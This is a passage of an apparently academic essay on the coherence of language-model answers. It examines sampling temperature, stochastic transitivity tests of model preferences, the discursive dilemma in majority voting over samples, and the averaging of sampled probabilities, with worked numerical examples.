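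Vul and colleagues' thinker also both spends the time and suffers from the mistakes. With a chatbot, the company pays for the computing and the user suffers from the wrong answer, so the best number of runs for the company may be too low for the user. There is also little reason to think that randomness saves computing time in general. Icard reports that most researchers now believe randomness doesn't make any infeasible problem feasible, at least as complexity theory usually defines feasible computing time.

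### Who is responsible for the randomness

The person who sets the temperature decides how much a model's answers vary. With the 0.70 forecast, a sampled answer is right 54% of the time at temperature 2, 58% at temperature 1, 64% at temperature 0.5 and 70% under greedy decoding. Keeling and Street saw the arbitrary choice of temperature as a problem for inferring credences from answers, and it is equally a problem for deciding who is to blame for random answers. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a client then decides by lottery whether to take an umbrella, the irrationality is the client's, not the forecaster's.

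Most people who use a chatbot never see a temperature setting, and even researchers can't always control it. Foster used temperature 1 wherever a commercial service accepted the setting, but some did not. In those cases the company decides how random the answers are, and the user may not know that chance is involved.

A user who does control the temperature can't always get the variation they want. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the raw scores of GPT-4o's two leading options differed by about 14. Turning that gap into probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 would take a temperature of 14/ln(0.70/0.30), or about 17, but the service allows at most 2. Further training can do more. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained small models to answer with the probabilities they state. In one test with unequal probabilities, this removed 47% of the excess gap between stated probabilities and answer frequencies,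 compared with 14% for the best decoding method.

Responsibility also depends on how far developers have trained the model. A base model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.70 is predicting text, and whoever samples from it has chosen to use that prediction as an answer. Developers who reward a model's sampled replies are training its answering behaviour directly, usually at a temperature they know. If their model still answers "no" to 30% of users when it could have worked out that "yes" is more likely to be right, the fault is partly in the weights, and lowering the temperature hides it without fixing it.

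Such a model could also tell every user that there is about a 70% chance the answer is yes, instead of choosing between "yes" and "no". The wording could vary between conversations without any two users getting contradictory answers, and each user could decide how to act on that probability.

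## Transitive preferences across repeated choices

A model can stay consistent across users by telling each of them the odds, but many tasks require a choice. For example, a shopping assistant may have to recommend one of two laptops, or a grading model may have to pick the better of two essays. If a model's choices vary at random, three of them can form a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. The norm of transitivity rules out such cycles in settled preferences. But a language model has only a probability of picking each option, so testers must first decide what transitivity requires of those probabilities.

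### What transitivity requires of probabilities

Write P(A over B) for the probability that a model picks A when it has to choose between A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity applies the norm to whichever option the model picks at least half the time:

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2

If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as high as the larger of the two, whereas the weak form requires only that it be at least 0.5. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, explains why one might expect the strong form to hold. If all options lie on a single scale of value, and only their positions on it affect the choice, then A and C are at least as far apart as A and B or B and C. The choice between A and C should therefore be at least as consistent as the other two. A chooser who gives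 each option a fixed score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and picks the option with the higher result always satisfies strong transitivity.

The random preference model describes a different kind of chooser, one with several rankings, each of them transitive. For each choice it draws one ranking at random and follows it, so P(A over B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. This limits the probabilities. Give each ranking a point if A is above B and another if B is above C, and take one away if A is above C. No ranking can score more than 1, because one that earns both points must also have A above C. The average score can't exceed 1 either, so

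P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

With up to five options, the random preference model requires only that this inequality hold for every ordered triple of options. With six or more, it requires additional conditions.

### Three cases

The same chooser can pass one of these tests and fail another. The last column below gives the chance that three independent choices, one for each pair, form a cycle.

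| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Random preference model | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, equally likely | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fails | holds | 33.3% |
| Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | holds | fails | fails | 33.0% |
| Coin-flipper | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | holds | holds | holds | 25% |

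The chooser with three rankings picks A over B two times in three, because ABC and CAB both put A above B. It also picks B over C two times in three, but it picks A over C only one time in three, because only ABC puts A above C. Weak transitivity therefore fails, although every single choice follows a transitive ranking. Because the chooser draws a new ranking for each choice, it produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27, for a total of 1/3. A chooser that drew one ranking and used it for all three choices would never cycle.

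If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9 and A over C with probability 0.6, its more frequent choices give the ranking ABC, so weak transitivity holds. But no mixture of rankings could produce all three probabilities. In a mixture that matched the first two, 10% of the rankings would put B above A and 10% would put C above B. At least 80% would therefore put A above B and B above C, so P(A over C) would be at least 0.8.

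The coin-flipper passes every test although it has no preferences, and its choices still form a cycle a quarter of the time. For three options, that is the highest rate possible under strong transitivity. The maximum is a third under the random preference model and a half under weak transitivity. A model reaches the weak transitivity maximum when it always picks A over B and B over C but is evenly split between A and C. Someone who judges a model by its sampled choices may therefore see frequent cycles even when its choice probabilities satisfy whichever of these conditions they apply.

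### Passing by ignoring the options

Most of the models in the earliest of these studies passed its test of transitivity. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, five base models and five chat models. The models chose between gambles such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. Three of the five sets of gambles came from the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive preferences in people. Each set had five gambles, which made ten pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models.

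Song and colleagues calculated 600 Bayes factors, two for each combination of language model, gamble set and format. One tests weak transitivity and the other tests the random preference model, each by comparing how well it accounts for the data with how well an unconstrained model does. They counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation and found only 11, ten against the random preference model and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

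With five gambles, only about 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak transitivity, and only 5% satisfy the random preference model. Flipping a coin for every choice gives probabilities in the middle of that 5%, so random answers would count as evidence for the random preference model. The base models' choices consistently supported it, which could mean that the base models have several coherent rankings or that they hardly respond to the gambles.

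Song and colleagues also pooled the answers from both orders of each pair. A model that always picked whichever gamble came first would then choose each gamble exactly half the time, so it would appear to choose at random even though its answers were completely predictable.

The models in Foster's game broke ties in much this way. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. Their index is 1 if a model splits its choices evenly and 0 if it always picks the same label. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1. The two Llama 3.1 models, close relatives of those in Song and colleagues' study, scored higher, at 0.836 and 0.269. A test of transitivity therefore needs separate evidence that the model responds to the content of the options. These results don't show that the Llama models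 in Song and colleagues' study passed by position alone, because a habit that decides between identical options may matter less when the options differ.

### Whether one score per option is enough

Within a single prompt, a language model behaves exactly as if it gave each option one noisy score. Buchanan and Foster use a standard result about softmax. Sampling a token at temperature T gives the same probabilities as adding independent random noise to each token's raw score and picking the token with the highest total. The noise is T times a draw from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. If a prompt lists options A, B and C, their raw scores put them in order, so the model's preferences among them cannot form a cycle.

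Preferences can form a cycle only across two or more prompts, because an option's score is fixed within a prompt but can change between prompts. To see how much the scores shift, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. This should have left the odds between the original two unchanged. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change threefold. Average values ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

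Some researchers nonetheless fit one set of utilities to choices from many prompts. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which argues that coherent value systems emerge in language models, does this with a statistical model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The model gives every option a utility and attributes the remaining inconsistencies to noise.

Buchanan and Foster's own fit shows what such a utility looks like. For a portfolio with an expected return of μ per cent and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of σ per cent, they assume

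utility = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. For GPT-4o they estimated a β of 0.007. A portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% then has a utility of 4.1, and one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20% has 8.2. A second estimated number, 0.381, converts the gap between utilities into a gap between raw scores of about 1.55, which means that GPT-4o should choose the riskier portfolio about 82% of the time. Across the seven open models, the formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in score gaps.

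These portfolio choices were nearly always transitive as well. Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios where a model's first two choices implied a ranking and checked whether the third choice agreed with it. It agreed in 85.7% of sets for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in 95.7% to 100% for the other eleven models.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reach the opposite conclusion about single rankings. They gave seven open models four sets of 50 items to compare in pairs. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

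Strong transitivity requires that if a language model tends to choose A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Researchers measured how far the model's choices fell short of this for every three items. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the closest statistical model with a single noisy ranking to see how large the shortfall would be by chance. The observed shortfall was nearly always significantly larger. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

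The result held within each wording and order, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain it. But the violations vary greatly in size. The average shortfall beyond what chance would produce was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With enough samples, even a tiny departure from a single ranking is statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues can be right as well as Buchanan and Foster. Chawla and colleagues tested portfolios and measured only which option a model favours, averaged over both orders of presentation. Buchanan and Foster tested jokes and cities and also measured how strongly the model favours an option, which they found unstable. Portfolios described by two numbers are also easier to rank consistently than jokes.

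Fitting a single utility to each option can hide the difference between indifference and disagreement among rankings. Suppose we fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score, to the chooser with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option wins as often as it loses, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. The chooser would appear indifferent, although it followed a strict ranking every time. When the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the fit recovers the order ABC but predicts 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82. It therefore shows the strongest preference between A and C, where the actual preference is weakest.

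Chawla and colleagues describe their result as a rejection of all "random utility models", but economists use this term more broadly. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, define a random utility model as one that adds a random term to each option's utility, where these terms may be correlated and may differ from option to option. For a finite set of options without ties, this is the same as the random preference model, since each draw of the random terms puts the options in some order. The chooser with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB is therefore a random utility maximiser in the economists' sense, though it violates both weak and strong transitivity.

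Chawla and colleagues reject a model in which noise is independent and equally large for every option. Thurstone's general model allows some options to be noisier than others, and it can violate strong transitivity while keeping one average score per option. Their result therefore doesn't rule out every model with a single noisy utility.

### Whether several rankings fit better

As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of up to five rankings. Each has a weight and its own set of scores, and the probability of choosing A is a weighted average:

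P(A over B) = Σₖ weightₖ × Pₖ(A over B)

Within ranking k, the model picks at random with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the scores θ:

Pₖ(A over B) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

The effective number of rankings counts them by weight, so it is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The mixture fitted to people's decisions about the runaway car has three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, an effective number of about 2.6. The most common one protects children and pregnant women, and the next protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar to the most common human one.

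The mixture predicted choices between pairs it had not seen at least as well as the single-score models in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the runaway car and the half-lives, and there was little or none on jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to jokes and cities having close to one ranking each, but their estimates include 3.12 rankings for Gemma 4 31B on jokes and 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on cities, so several rankings don't guarantee better predictions. In simulations, the method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer, so the highest counts are doubtful.

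The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of rankings was 1.00, yet all eight showed significant violations of strong transitivity. A single ranking with this kind of noise cannot produce them, so they must have another cause, such as correlated noise, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate from multiple rankings.

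In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce a model's choices. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being, at six levels of severity. With each pair shown in both orders, this gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all. The models answered "1" or "2" without reasoning, and the researchers avoided sampling noise by using the token probabilities of these answers.

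- Weak transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets.
- Eight sets followed one ranking decisively, with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair. Six of these came from GPT-5.2.
- A mixture of rankings could account for 13 sets. To check this, a computer searched for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

The mixture test makes almost no allowance for small deviations. Suppose a model picks A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with 0.99 and A over C with 0.95. It follows the ranking ABC almost perfectly, but it fails the test because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. Chawla and colleagues' comparison is more lenient, because the mixture only has to predict better than a single ranking. Mixtures may therefore approximate the choices better than single rankings do and still be wrong in detail, and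 the 13 sets don't show how wrong.

A more serious problem is that the rankings depended on which act the prompt listed first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's combinations, physical harm went from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad. A mixture could include both rankings, but then the order of the acts in the prompt, which is morally irrelevant, would decide which one applied.

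Averaging each model's 12 sets nearly eliminated these problems. The averages of four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the random preference model, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Gemini's average passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 sets did. Averaging can cancel opposite violations. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 in one order and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in the other, neither set could come from a mixture of rankings, but their averages are all 0.5, the same as a coin-flipper's.

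Some of the rankings in Chawla and colleagues' mixtures could be effects of the prompt instead of different sets of values. Their main analysis pools four wordings and both orders, and the mixture does not account for the order of the options, though they suggest a more flexible model that would.

Wasson and colleagues think there are no grounds for saying that a model weighs moral violations if it can't rank them. They add that a transitive ranking is necessary for weighing but doesn't prove it, and the coin-flipper supports this. Their results apply only to answers given without reasoning, so they leave open whether reasoning first would make the choices more transitive.

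### One irrational agent or several rational ones

In their "parliament of thoughts" interpretation, Chawla and colleagues compare a model's choices to votes in a group whose members each have consistent preferences. Millions of people with incompatible values wrote the text that models learn from, and many raters with different standards judged the models' replies. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had several rankings. They have no independent evidence, from reasoning texts or activations, that the rankings exist inside the models.

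Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that random choice may come from differences between people or from one person who chooses differently on different occasions. Choices between pairs often aren't enough to tell which. Si gives the example of a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. This violates strong transitivity. It could come from a group in which 58% prefer KitKat, then M&M's, then fruit snacks, and the rest have other fixed rankings, or equally from one person who finds chocolate hard to compare with fruit.

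Si represents the second explanation by dividing the difference in value between two options by the difficulty of comparing them, so harder comparisons give probabilities closer to one half. If difficulty can vary freely from pair to pair, this account is equivalent to weak transitivity. One person with a fixed ranking could therefore produce the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 if A and C are hard to compare, but no group of consistent people could. A group can produce 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which one person of this kind cannot.

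By this criterion, Wasson and colleagues' results favour one ranking with some hard comparisons over several rankings, since 36 sets satisfied weak transitivity and only 13 satisfied the random preference model. But weak transitivity is also easier to satisfy. With five gambles, 12% of the possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy it, compared with 5% for the random preference model.

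Even if we treat the model as a group, whoever pays for its choices can still lose money. Suppose a model holds C, and a trader offers to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C again, and so on. The trader charges a cent per swap and repeats each offer until the model accepts. If the price is too small to affect the choices, a model that draws from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB pays about 67 cents per hundred offers. A model that picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 pays about 64 cents, and one that chooses at random pays 50. A chooser with a single noisy ranking that also picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time would pay only about 4 cents under the Bradley–Terry model, because it would hardly ever swap A for C. As with the married couple who lose to a bookmaker, the loss alone doesn't show that any one thinker is irrational.

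For factual questions, the model could also be one rational but uncertain thinker. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of the 50 cities by population put it 41st, and two other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and think a well-calibrated model should show no intransitivity on factual questions.

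Suppose a thinker is certain that Chicago is larger than Seattle, and gives Denver a 40% chance of being larger than both and a 60% chance of being smaller than both. It then has credence 0.6 that Seattle is larger than Denver and 0.6 that Chicago is larger than Denver. These credences obey the probability axioms but violate strong transitivity, which would require the credence that Chicago is larger than Denver to be 1.

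The axioms don't require weak transitivity either. Someone who gives a credence of one third to each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, from largest to smallest city, is coherent, though their best guesses would be that A is larger than B, B is larger than C and C is larger than A. The axioms do imply the inequality behind the random preference model. Suppose a model has credences of 0.9 that A is larger than B, 0.9 that B is larger than C and 0.6 that A is larger than C. A bettor can sell it $1 tickets on the first two claims for $1.80 in total and buy a $1 ticket on the third from it for $0.60. The bettor takes in $1.20 and owes at most $1 on balance when the tickets are settled, so the model loses at least $0.20 whatever the true order. If answer frequencies are credences, then answers to factual questions should be judged by the random preference model rather than by weak transitivity.

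With values there is no fact for the model to be uncertain about in this way, and what matters is whether a ranking persists. Each member of a real parliament uses the same ranking from one vote to the next. None of these four studies of language models can show whether a model does the same, because they put each comparison in a separate prompt. If a model drew one ranking at the start of a conversation and kept it, its choices in that conversation would never form a cycle. Consistent answers wouldn't prove that it had kept one ranking, because it could read its earlier choices and avoid contradicting them. Better evidence would be early choices that predicted later ones between different options. For example, a model that spared a child instead of an executive might also spare a pregnant woman instead of a doctor.

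Wasson and colleagues cite a proposal that language models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, and suggest testing for this with the random preference model. But a language model that draws a ranking at random doesn't match rankings to users. Someone who would protect children first may get an answer based on the ranking that protects executives, and can't tell from that single answer that another ranking could have produced the opposite one.

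## What majority votes and averages preserve

Because a single answer from a model is a random draw, many systems sample several answers and combine them, usually by majority vote for answers in words and by mean or median for probabilities. The combined answer can be more accurate than a single sample, but it can also break a coherence norm that every sample obeys.

### Consistent answers with an inconsistent majority

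Suppose a law firm has a language model read the papers in a lawsuit. The plaintiff should win if there was a contract and the defendant's conduct breached its alleged terms, and otherwise lose. The firm runs the model three times, and each run answers all three questions:

| | Was there a contract? | Did the conduct breach the alleged terms? | Should the plaintiff win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | yes |
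| Sample 2 | yes | no | no |
| Sample 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every sample is consistent, but the majority answers are that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the plaintiff should lose. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik 2016) describes three judges whose majority votes conflict in the same way. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases around 1990 (Camps, Mora and Saumell 2010, *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*). Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma, and the voting cycle produced by the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB is a version of it.

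The inconsistency comes from turning shares into verdicts. The shares of "yes" are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which obey the probability axioms, as answer frequencies always do when each sample answers all the questions consistently. A majority vote then turns 2/3 into "yes" and 1/3 into "no". One person with coherent credences can reach inconsistent verdicts in the same way, as the circular best guesses about city sizes showed.

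Drawing more samples may make an inconsistent result more likely. If the three patterns in the table are equally likely, a majority vote is inconsistent 22% of the time with three samples and more than 99% of the time with 101. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, prove that as the number of voters n grows, the probability of such a result is zero, falls exponentially, falls in proportion to 1/√n, or doesn't fall, depending on how the votes are distributed. It doesn't fall for a model that says "yes" to each of two unrelated questions 70% of the time, because the model says "yes" to both only 49% of the time, which is less than a majority.

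### List and Pettit's theorem and the ways out

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with another rule of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose several voters judge p, q, "p and q" and the negations of all three. No rule for combining their judgments meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
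- It counts every voter equally.
- It settles each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, in the same way for every proposition.
- Its verdicts are always consistent, and it always accepts either a proposition or its negation.

This can be proved briefly for three voters. If the rule counts voters equally and treats all propositions alike, its verdict on a proposition depends only on how many votes the proposition gets. When a proposition gets two votes, its negation gets one, and the rule must accept exactly one of them. So the rule either accepts every proposition with two votes and rejects every proposition with one, or does the reverse. In the lawsuit, the first kind of rule accepts that there was a contract and that there was a breach, but denies that there were both. The second kind denies each claim separately but accepts that both are true.

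A consistent result therefore requires giving up one of the conditions. Most proposals give up the requirement that each question be settled by its own votes. Under what Camps and colleagues call the premise-based criterion, the firm would vote on the contract and the breach and infer that the plaintiff wins. Under the conclusion-based criterion, it would vote only on whether the plaintiff wins, and the plaintiff would lose.

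Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose the model judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, its errors on the two premises are independent, and the firm takes five samples. If there was both a contract and a breach, voting on the premises reaches the right verdict 70% of the time and voting on the conclusion only 48%. If only one premise is true, voting on the conclusion is right 93% of the time and voting on the premises 86%.

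Alternatively, the firm could accept only answers with more than two thirds of the votes and leave the other questions open. If more than two thirds of the samples find a contract and more than two thirds find a breach, more than a third must find both, so "the plaintiff should lose" can't also pass the threshold. In the lawsuit no answer passes, because the highest share is exactly two thirds.

Camps and colleagues' method raises a claim's support to at least that of the weakest claim in any set that implies it. Here the contract and the breach each have support of 2/3, so the support for the plaintiff winning rises from 1/3 to 2/3, which ties with the support for losing. The other two questions also tie, for similar reasons, so the method leaves all three undecided.

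A firm could also return the most common complete set of answers, which is consistent if every sampled set is. Here each set occurs once, so the firm would have to break a three-way tie.

### Medians and means of probabilities

Suppose instead that three samples give probabilities for tomorrow's weather, where exactly one of rain, snow and dry weather will occur:

| | Rain | Snow | Dry | Sum | Brier score if it rains |
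|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Sample 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Sample 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.667 |

People often choose the median because one extreme answer hardly moves it. But these medians add up to 0.9, which exposes the system to a Dutch book. The mean has a slightly better Brier score than the medians whatever the weather, as one would expect from Joyce's accuracy argument.

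With only two options, the medians always sum to 1, because the median probability of "no rain" is 1 minus the median probability of rain. A test that compared only claims and their negations would therefore miss the problem. Dividing the medians by their sum makes them add up to 1, but the result depends on how the options are grouped. Dry weather gets 0.333 if rain and snow are separate options. If each sample's probabilities of rain and snow are first added together as "wet", the medians are 0.7 and 0.3, and dry weather gets 0.3.

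The mean avoids this. Each axiom of probability requires certain sums of credences to be equal or a credence to be at least 0. If every sample meets such a requirement, so does their mean. When the samples break the axioms in different directions, the mean can be more coherent than the samples are, as the convexity result implies.

What the mean doesn't preserve is Bayesian updating. Suppose one sample gives a cloudy morning a probability of 0.8 and rain, if the morning is cloudy, 0.9. Another sample gives 0.2 and 0.1. The morning is cloudy. If the system updates each sample and then averages, its credence in rain is

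(0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5

If it averages first and then updates, its credence in rain is its average credence in "cloudy and rainy" divided by its average credence in "cloudy":

[(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2] / [(0.8 + 0.2) / 2] = 0.37 / 0.5 = 0.74

The second result is higher because updating gives more weight to the sample that expected clouds. A system that puts new evidence into every prompt and averages the replies follows the first order. Tonight its credence in rain given clouds is 0.74, but if clouds appear, its credence in rain will be 0.50. A bookmaker can therefore guarantee it a loss by spreading bets over time, as in Talbott's example.

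Averaging the probabilities of rain given clouds directly would give no extra weight on rain to the sample that expected clouds, which one could argue was merely lucky, since both samples came from the same weights. But this makes the averages inconsistent with one another. The average probability of clouds is 0.5 and that of rain given clouds is 0.5, which implies 0.25 for "cloudy and rainy", while the average of that probability is 0.37. The averages therefore satisfy the probability axioms only if the system averages unconditional probabilities and calculates conditional ones from them.

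Taking the geometric mean of each outcome's probabilities, then rescaling the means to add up to 1, gives the same result whether it is done before or after updating. In the cloud example, the result is 0.5 either way. But, like the rescaled median, this method depends on how the outcomes are grouped. For the first two samples in the table, it gives dry weather a probability of 0.21 if rain and snow are separate outcomes and 0.18 if they are merged.

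### Why averaging improves accuracy

Averaging also guarantees a Brier score no worse than the samples' average score. The Brier score is a squared error, so that average is the sum of bias² and variance, as in Hägele and colleagues' experiments. The bias² is the score of the mean, so the mean's score is lower by exactly the variance, whether or not the claim is true. In the table, if it rains, the three samples have an average score of 0.793 and the mean has a score of 0.667. The difference of 0.127 is the variance summed over the three options (the figures are rounded).

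The guarantee is about the average sample. Sample 1 scored 0.26 and would have been the better forecast, but nobody could have known that in advance.

### When a majority is more accurate than one answer

No such guarantee exists for majority votes. The standard calculation goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If a model answers a yes-no question correctly with probability 0.7, a majority of five independent samples is correct with probability

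0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.84

If the probability is 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.32. With 25 samples, 0.7 rises to 0.98 and 0.4 falls to 0.15.

A test usually contains both kinds of question. Suppose the model answers half of them correctly with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.4. A single sample is right 55% of the time, and a majority vote of five samples is right 58% of the time. With unlimited samples, the vote is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, so accuracy falls to 50%, below that of a single sample.

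Calibration limits the gain too. If the model's likelier answer has a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, one sample is right 58% of the time, as the calculation for probability matching showed, and a majority of five is right 63% of the time. Voting can't raise accuracy above 70%, the accuracy of always giving the likelier answer. Even a unanimous vote can't make the answer more certain than that, because the samples contain no evidence about the world that the model lacked.

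With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If it has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, it will win nearly every vote over many samples. The result depends on whether the wrong votes are spread over many answers or concentrated on a single one.

### Majority voting over reasoning texts

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for models that reason before answering. Their method samples many reasoning texts for a question and returns the most common final answer. They called it self-consistency, but it measures how often answers to the same question agree, not whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on the school word problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to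 74.4%. It also claims that accuracy always rises with more samples, which the mixed test above contradicts.

A majority vote can miss a right answer that is among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, ran three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems in mathematics. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer had been outvoted in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, none of the samples was right, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

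Another experiment replaced the majority answer when at least five of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the answer. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When six of the eight had to agree, programs corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none, but changes were so rare that these counts are uncertain.

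Majority voting can slightly raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 or more samples from two small models on each of the 198 questions in the hardest version of the science test GPQA. Voting over 64 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions.

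This is the jury calculation for 0.4 on a large scale. The count makes voting look worse than it was overall, because a question on which voting lowered accuracy from 3% to zero counts as much as any other. But some losses were large, up to 47 percentage points for Qwen. Agreement between samples also didn't identify the questions on which voting was safe. Among the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

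These two models didn't have the long reasoning training that is now common, and that training changes how errors are distributed. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights were the same. Each answered every problem eight times. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same. If three of five wrong samples give one answer and two give another, this probability is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4), or 0.4.

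Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.650 to 0.771 for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA. That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled on a set of 500 maths problems, where going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned.

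Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting each vote by the model's confidence, on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. Even with the same 8-billion-parameter weights, answers with a higher token probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

Outside tests with short answers, the gains may be smaller still. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds that voting improves the results of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) by less than the 5 to 17 points earlier work found for single replies. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about videos, against 78.5 for a single call. The best of the three runs scored 80.2, so a gap of about one point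 could be chance.

### Correlated errors

Researchers often explain such results by saying that the errors of one model are correlated. On any given question, the samples are in fact independent, since the system draws each one afresh from the same distribution. The correlation appears across a whole test, because a model that favours a wrong answer to some question repeats it in most of its samples. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between n voters into an effective number of independent votes:

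effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the calibrated questions above, where the more likely answer has a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, ρ is about 0.14. Eight samples are then equivalent to about four independent votes, and taking more samples can never raise that above about seven.

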